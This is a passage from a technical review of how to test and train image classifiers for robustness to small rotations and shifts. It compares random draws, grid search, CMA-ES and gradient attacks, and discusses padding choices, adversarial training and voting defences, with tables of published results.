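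The differentiable renderer's poor result is harder to interpret. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. They warn that its results are not directly comparable with the others, because lighting and the fineness of object surfaces differed slightly between the two renderers, but they still believe the finite-difference gradients were more stable and informative. If they are right, an attacker with full access to a model and an approximate renderer may do better by estimating gradients from queries than by using the exact derivatives.

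### How CMA-ES searches

Finite differences need more queries per step as the number of parameters grows. An evolution strategy avoids estimating slopes by drawing a group of candidates, keeping the better ones and using them to decide where to draw the next group. It is a zeroth-order search, which means it uses only the model's outputs. Recent studies most often use a version called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES).

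CMA-ES draws its candidates from a normal distribution, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre:

θ ~ N(μ, σ²C)

Here θ is a list of parameter values, μ is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and the matrix C describes its shape. The search queries each candidate, ranks them, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones:

μ_new = Σₘ wₘ·θ₍ₘ₎

where θ₍ₘ₎ is the candidate in place m and higher places get larger weights. It then updates σ and C.

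Suppose the cloud starts at an angle of 0 degrees and a shift of 0 pixels, and the three best candidates are (8, 1), (10, 2) and (12, 3). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new centre is (9.4, 1.7). Larger angles go with larger shifts in these candidates, so C stretches the cloud in that direction, and the next candidates tend to change both parameters together. If good candidates keep appearing in the same direction, σ grows and the search takes longer steps. Otherwise, the cloud shrinks around a promising point.

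The update uses only the order of the candidates, so rescaling the loss doesn't affect it. A nearly flat loss still gives a ranking unless the differences round to zero. The cloud of candidates can also span several low peaks at first, which a gradient step can't do. But once the cloud has shrunk, it can get stuck like any local search, so most programs restart it from elsewhere. The evolution strategy that did worse than ten random draws in Barbany Mayor's tests kept modifying its single best transformation.

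The best direct comparison with a gradient over three parameters comes from *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Park and Park, 2026), which has the opposite aim. It looks for the rotation that makes a model most confident, to undo a harmful one. The models process point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners record. The table gives classification accuracy for ModelNet40 and, for the other two datasets, the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

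| Dataset, arbitrary 3D rotations | No correction | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | Best rotation, chosen with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNetPart (parts of objects) | 0.351 | 0.500 | 0.606 | 0.845 |
| S3DIS (indoor scenes) | 0.338 | 0.440 | 0.523 | 0.752 |
| ModelNet40 (whole objects) | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.861 |

CMA-ES beats gradient ascent on every dataset with the same number of queries, even though gradient ascent had full access to the model. Most comparisons of attacks don't match the budget this way. However, the scores also depend on the objective. High confidence only roughly tracks accuracy, so much of the gap to the last column may come from the objective rather than the search. The full range of 3D rotations is also a much larger space than 30 degrees of rotation in the plane.

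CMA-ES has also found small harmful changes in rendered images. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) starts from a correctly classified image and searches nearby camera and light settings within the range that the training images cover. Subtle changes of perspective fooled ResNet18 and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. The networks were most sensitive to the camera's position and the point it was aimed at.

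Bayesian optimisation could also replace the grid. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next query, which would suit a slow renderer. It has rarely been used in this work, but it would be easy to test against DIRECT and CMA-ES over angles and shifts.

### Searching 69 parameters

The largest recent test replaces the transformed photograph with an artificial scene. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) wrote programs that turn a list of 13 to 69 numbers into an image and its correct answer. The numbers set the camera, the lighting, the furniture and the pose of a human figure. The threat model is therefore every scene the programs can draw.

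Each network was tested with two million queries, half using a variant of DIRECT that favours local search and half using CMA-ES, and on 65,536 random scenes for comparison. The table shows the worst result from each method, averaged over five networks trained on random scenes.

| Task | Parameters | Worst random scene | Worst scene found by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a chair in a simple room (loss) | 13 | 0.004 | 4.5 |
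| Estimating the slope of a surface (error in degrees) | 25 | 5.5 | 43 |
| Estimating body pose (error in millimetres) | 49 | 114 | 510 |
| Marking a chair among up to eight objects (loss) | 69 | 0.016 | 1.9 |

On the simple room, the search found a loss more than a thousand times higher than that of any random scene. The search used 30 times as many queries, and Nugent and Deng did not run two million random scenes as a control, but the search method probably explains much of such a large gap. They don't report how often DIRECT found the worst scene and how often CMA-ES did, so their results don't show which of the two is better.

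Random testing also ranked the networks in the wrong order. Nugent and Deng trained a second group of networks with CMA-ES, which kept searching for scenes that gave the network a high loss. On random scenes from the simple room, the worst loss of these networks averaged 0.030, compared with 0.004 for networks trained the ordinary way. When the search chose the scenes, the worst loss averaged 0.64 for the CMA-ES networks and 4.5 for the ordinary ones.

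But more queries don't guarantee a worse scene. In a test of SAM 3, a large model that marks objects in images, CMA-ES reached a loss of 2.98 on the simple room after a million queries, while one of the 65,536 random scenes reached 3.29. On the room with more objects, CMA-ES did better, with 0.79 against 0.32 for the random scenes. Including a few thousand random queries in any search takes little extra compute and helps guard against a cloud of samples that shrinks around the wrong peak.

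The searches missed failures in other networks too. For each task, Nugent and Deng had 25 networks, five from each of five training methods, and the searches used two million queries per network, or 50 million in total. They then tried the worst scenes from each network on all the others. This takes hardly any extra queries, yet on the 69-parameter task it more than doubled the average worst loss of the networks trained with CMA-ES, from 0.35 to 0.81.

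The loss rose by an average factor of 2.65 for the networks trained with CMA-ES and at most 1.58 for those from each of the other four training methods, although the absolute increase was larger for two of those four groups. Training with a search may therefore make a network's worst cases harder for a search to find, as well as making the network more robust. The same problem affects ManiFool's scores. Even with the pooled scenes, the networks trained with CMA-ES had the lowest worst-case error on all four tasks. Across the tasks, it was about a third of the error after ordinary training.

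How the program uses its parameters also affects what a search can find. In an early version of the simple room, a scrambling function computed each object's colour from its position, size and other settings, so moving an object even slightly changed its colour. The colours of the floor and walls depended in the same way on the room's size and the camera's direction. Searching each of the CMA-ES-trained networks separately found an average worst loss of 0.17, but also testing each network on the scenes found for the others raised it to 1.66. In the final version, colour depends on its own parameters, and the two figures are 0.64 and 0.72. Nugent and Deng made other changes at the same time and retrained the networks, so colour may not explain the whole difference. But DIRECT and CMA-ES both rely on nearby parameter values giving similar results, which was often not the case in the early version.

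## How should robustness to a few-parameter transformation be tested and trained for?

A classifier's accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. For rotations and shifts, the limit from a gradient attack can be far too high and can hide large differences between classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained networks on transformations found by gradient search, with and without a penalty for giving different outputs on the original and transformed copies of an image. They tested each network with a gradient attack and with the 775-point grid. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

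| Network | Natural (%) | Gradient attack (%) | Grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 92.19 | 88.84 | 64.26 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty | 89.70 | 88.15 | 77.72 |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 71.11 | 65.01 | 33.40 |
| CIFAR-100, penalty | 68.44 | 66.04 | 52.58 |

The penalty raises accuracy under grid search by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on CIFAR-100, but it seems to make almost no difference under the gradient attack. A tester who ran only the gradient attack might well have dropped the penalty, since it lowers natural accuracy.

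### Does a win for random search mean that the network hides its gradient?

In work on pixel attacks, when random search beats a gradient attack, it is a warning sign of gradient masking, which means that the defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on gradient masking, and it broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One symptom it lists is that sampling 100,000 or more random points turns up adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) made this part of a checklist for testing defences. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies the checklist to Sabre, a defence whose original tests included neither a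 gradient-free attack nor random noise.

The diagnosis only partly fits rotations and shifts. It fits in the broad sense that the gradient over angle and shift is of little use to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues even include networks whose operations are all differentiable but where following the gradient doesn't lead to the highest loss. The flat regions in MNIST's loss landscapes also resemble the vanishing gradients they describe.

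But the standard networks of Engstrom and colleagues have no defence that could mask gradients, and their gradients are correct at the point where the attacker computes them. The usual remedy for masking doesn't carry over well either. Athalye and colleagues keep the problematic layer in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. An attacker could do this with the bilinear sampler, but the low peaks in the loss that come from the network itself would remain.

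People also expect gradient attacks to beat random search because random changes achieve almost nothing in a search over thousands of pixels. With only three parameters, ten random draws often suffice, so random search can beat a gradient attack even on an ordinary network. This result shows that the gradient attack is inadequate for this threat model, but it isn't evidence that the network is masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend rotations and translations as an extra test for general-purpose defences because gradient masking doesn't affect a brute-force search over them.

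Two of their other checks can mislead a tester here. One is to double the number of gradient steps and see whether the attack improves. An attack stuck at a poor local maximum won't improve, so it passes this check however badly it has failed. The other is to remove the limits on the attack and confirm that it always succeeds. A rotation attack that works correctly can still fail this check, because a full circle contains every possible rotation and some images, such as a picture of a plain ball, look much the same at every angle.

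### Choosing the ranges and the software settings

The ranges should include only transformations that keep the true label, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Yang and colleagues suggest having people label rotated images and setting the limit at the angle where they start to take longer. Theau and Ducoffe based their ranges on flight conditions. They treat 10 to 15 degrees of roll as heavy turbulence or a tight approach, and 20 to 30 degrees as extreme conditions, because airliners rarely bank more steeply.

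Testing several ranges is better than testing one. True worst-case accuracy can't rise as the range widens, so a measured rise means that the search missed a transformation that fools the model. This can easily happen with grids. Five evenly spaced values between −2 and 2 pixels are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, while five between −3 and 3 are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. The two grids share only the zero, so the wider one can miss a failure that the narrower one found. Adding every fooling transformation found in the narrower range to the wider search prevents such a rise.

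The software settings are also part of the threat model. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, describe theirs unusually fully, including the sampler, the rule for filling empty space, and whether the coordinates run to the centres or the outer edges of the corner pixels. They resize the photograph, crop it, transform it, and only then rescale the pixel values for the network. This order matters because rescaling usually subtracts the average colour, so filling empty corners with zeros after that step makes them a mid-tone instead of black.

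Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so a classifier might fail just because part of the object is missing. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and training new networks on the padded images.

| Classifier | Grid accuracy, usual frame (%) | Grid accuracy, black canvas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2.80 | 6.55 |
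| CIFAR-10, augmented | 58.90 | 63.64 |
| ImageNet, standard | 31.42 | 15.38 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 32.90 | 28.51 |

Cropping accounts for at most a few percentage points of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the networks did worse when padding kept the whole image in the frame. Shifts alone reduced the standard ImageNet network's accuracy to 28.03 per cent with padding, compared with 60.42 per cent without it. Some of this difference may come from training, since the networks tested with padding were newly trained on padded images.

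The choice of filling matters more. Engstrom and colleagues also compared black corners with mirror padding, which reflects the image at its border. (The figures for black filling match those in the 2017 version of the study, not the later results in the table above.)

| CIFAR-10 network | Grid accuracy, black filling (%) | Grid accuracy, mirror padding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.08 | 5.37 |
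| Pixel-robust | 7.20 | 12.89 |
| Augmented with black filling | 59.87 | 40.55 |
| Augmented with mirror padding | 41.46 | 53.95 |
| Augmented with both | 56.95 | 52.60 |

An augmented network loses 12 to 19 points when the test uses a filling it never saw in training. It has evidently learned to handle rotated images with one kind of border. Whether the standard or the pixel-robust network does better also depends on the filling. A tester should therefore use the filling that matches the real system, or report results for both. A tilted camera captures new scenery at the edges, which neither filling reproduces well.

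A mask can avoid the problem for rotations, but not for shifts. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) blacks out everything outside a circle, so rotating the image pushes no corners out of the frame and creates no new border. The mask also hides part of the photograph.

### From a few random draws to a finer grid

Trying ten random transformations per image is a sensible first test. It takes little computation, often exposes a fragile network, and provides a baseline for more sophisticated searches. Accuracy under a single random transformation is also worth reporting because it estimates the classifier's average accuracy when all allowed transformations are equally likely.

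Averages of this kind are still common. In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested ImageNet networks over a grid of shifts and reported that accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points for the ordinary network and 5 for their modified ones. Such averages are useful but are a poor guide to the worst case. The augmented CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues loses no accuracy under one random transformation but 31 percentage points under the grid. Testing more random transformations closes this gap only slowly. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

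The next test is a grid search, which should vary all the parameters together. On the augmented CIFAR-10 network, natural accuracy is 90.02 per cent, and it falls by 13.7 points under rotations alone and by 11.0 under shifts alone. Together, these failures can account for a loss of at most 24.7 points, which would leave accuracy at 65.3 per cent. The full grid lowers it to 58.90 per cent, so for at least 6 per cent of the images, no rotation or shift alone causes an error, but a combination does.

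Bounja and Sakat explain one reason why the separate effects of a rotation and a shift don't sum to their combined effect. If a white pixel lies between two black ones, a rotation that moves the sampling point 0.3 pixels to the right lowers the bilinearly sampled value from 1 to 0.7. A shift that moves the point 0.3 pixels to the left does the same. Adding the two changes predicts a value of 0.4, but together the movements cancel and the pixel stays white. When they used formulas for the combined effect to choose harmful transformations of CIFAR-10 images, the predicted label changed 51 times, compared with 41 times when they added the separate effects.

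The tester should then refine the grid until accuracy stops falling. Yang and colleagues refined theirs once, from 775 points to 7,500 (ten values for each shift and 75 angles), when testing networks they had trained with worst-of-10.

| Network | 775 points (%) | 7,500 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no penalty | 89.75 | 89.29 |
| SVHN, penalty | 92.17 | 91.79 |
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 70.35 | 68.28 |
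| CIFAR-10, penalty | 75.89 | 74.58 |
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 38.21 | 36.04 |
| CIFAR-100, penalty | 49.30 | 47.95 |

Testing on a grid with ten times as many points lowers accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, and the networks trained with the penalty remain more accurate. The coarse grid is therefore good enough to compare these networks, though it slightly overstates how robust they are.

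The finer grid probably misses some failures that the coarse one finds. Ten evenly spaced values between −3 and 3 pixels include neither 0 nor 1.5, so most of the old points are not in the new grid. Halving every gap in the coarse grid is safer because the resulting 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 points include all of the original 775, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall. The tester needs to run the new points only on images that the network classified correctly at every point of the first grid. For the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, that is 280 images out of 10,000, and the refinement takes 1.2 million forward passes, compared with 7.75 million for the first grid. A more robust network requires more passes at this stage because more of its images need retesting.

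ImageNet needs a finer grid more than CIFAR-10 does. Engstrom and colleagues used five values between −24 and 24 pixels, so their grid shifts the image in 12-pixel steps, although a one-pixel shift can change a network's prediction. The standard classifier's 31.42 per cent accuracy on this grid is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and a finer grid would probably give a lower figure. Trying every whole-pixel shift with 31 angles would take 49 × 49 × 31 = 74,431 passes per image, which is feasible for a sample of a thousand images but not for the whole test set.

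Testing only whole-pixel shifts can also miss failures, as Michaeli and Soudry found with adaptive polyphase sampling, so at least one refinement should include shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

With four or more parameters, a method such as GeoRobust can replace the grid. A report should then give the number of forward and backward passes for each search, along with step sizes and other settings, so that readers can tell whether a search did better because of its method or because it used more computation. Carlini and colleagues also advise combining attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if the random draws, the grid and every other search fail on it. This gives a lower, and therefore tighter, upper bound on robust accuracy than the best single search.

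Failing to find a transformation that fools a network doesn't prove that none exists. For small networks, a verifier like the one from Batten and colleagues can give a guaranteed lower limit on robustness. Theau and Ducoffe hope to make exact verification practical by using GeoRobust to narrow the range first. Within ten rounds, the boxes it still marked as promising covered less than a fifth of the roll angles between −15 and 15 degrees. But GeoRobust has not proved the other angles safe and may return to them later, so a verifier that checked only the promising boxes would leave a gap in the proof.

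### Pixel changes on top of rotations and shifts

An attacker may be able to rotate and shift an image and also alter its pixels slightly. Gradients work well over pixels and a grid works well over angle and shift, so the natural approach is to run PGD at each grid point. For each angle and pair of shifts, the tester transforms the image, runs PGD on its pixels, and keeps the combination of transformation and pixel change that does the most harm.

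The pixel changes should come after the transformation. If they come first, bilinear sampling weakens them by averaging neighbouring pixels, and the limit ε no longer describes the image the network receives.

Engstrom and colleagues ran this combined attack for a range of pixel limits and found that the losses of accuracy roughly add up. For example, if pixel changes alone cause a loss of 20 points and transformations alone cause a loss of 30, both together cause a loss of about 50. If the same images were vulnerable to both attacks, the combined loss would be closer to 30. But the two attacks don't necessarily fool separate sets of images, because some images may fail only under a combination. Testing robustness to each attack separately can make a classifier look much safer than it is against an attacker who can use both.

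The full combination, with 20 PGD steps at each of 775 grid points, needs 15,500 forward and 15,500 backward passes per image. A tester could instead run PGD only at the ten grid points with the highest loss, which takes about an eightieth as many PGD steps, and run the full combination on a few hundred images to check how much this misses.

### Training needs a fast search

Training for worst-case robustness means choosing the weights w that solve

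min over w of the average of [ max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y), over all allowed δu, δv and θ ]

where the average runs over the training images. The inner search happens every time training uses an image. A full grid would make training hundreds of times slower, so Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 and trained on the transformation it selected. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, and training took about six times as long.

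| Training | Natural (%) | Grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one random transformation | 90.02 | 58.90 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet, one random transformation | 65.96 | 32.90 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14 | 52.76 |

Worst-of-10 training improves accuracy under grid search by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and it also raises natural accuracy. This is a fair test because the grid search is much stronger than the search used in training. A network can learn to resist one particular search, so testing it with the same search tends to overstate its robustness.

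Yang and colleagues compared worst-of-10 with five gradient steps as the inner search. Their penalty in the next table is the KL divergence, which measures how much the network's probabilities for the original and transformed images differ.

| CIFAR-10 training | Grid accuracy, no penalty (%) | Grid accuracy, KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 58.29 | 73.50 |
| Worst-of-10 | 71.17 | 77.34 |
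| Five gradient steps | 69.74 | 78.89 |

Gradient search does slightly better than worst-of-10 with the penalty but slightly worse without it, for unclear reasons. Without the penalty, it also does worse on SVHN, by 3 points. So gradient search is not reliably better than worst-of-10, which takes about as much computing time.

The penalty matters more than the choice between these two searches. Training with the penalty and just one random transformation per image gives higher grid accuracy than worst-of-10 training without it. Going from worst-of-10 to worst-of-20 raised grid accuracy only from 77.34 to 77.52 per cent and took about three times as long. Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its grid accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised networks a little. But they report good results over a wide range of strengths, so this is unlikely to explain gains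 of 6 to 15 points.

Networks with built-in symmetry need the same test, because a design that handles quarter turns won't necessarily handle a turn of 12 degrees. Yang and colleagues tested a network that also applies copies of its filters rotated in 90-degree steps. Its natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.39 per cent, but its grid accuracy was only 16.85 per cent. Training on random rotations raised grid accuracy to 71.64 per cent, still below that of the ordinary network trained with one random transformation and the penalty.

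### Voting over several transformed copies

A classifier can also be made more robust without further training. Engstrom and colleagues made a few copies of each input, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent of the image's width, and chose the label the network predicted most often. If only a small share of nearby transformations fool the network, it should classify most of the copies correctly even when the input itself fools it.

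Voting raised the grid accuracy of the standard ImageNet network from 31.42 to 40.21 per cent, and that of the worst-of-10 network from 52.76 to 56.45. On CIFAR-10, the best network reached 81.52 per cent with voting and 71.15 without. Voting works less well for networks never trained on rotated images. The standard CIFAR-10 network's natural accuracy dropped from 92.62 to 80.37 per cent, and the standard MNIST network's grid accuracy fell from 26.02 to 18.80. An attacker can rotate the image by 30 degrees and the vote may add another 15, which takes the image far outside such a network's training data.

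Similar methods are now used to defend against pixel attacks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines a network's internal features over slightly shifted or rotated copies of the input. Shifts and rotations both helped a ResNet-50, but shifts generally worked better, partly because rotation needs interpolation, which introduces errors.

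Random copies make testing harder, because the same image can get a different answer each time. If the vote is wrong by chance 1 per cent of the time at every grid point, a search over 775 points will almost certainly find a wrong answer, even though no transformation is especially harmful. The tester should repeat the vote with new copies at each transformation that seems to fool the classifier, and report how often the answer is wrong there.
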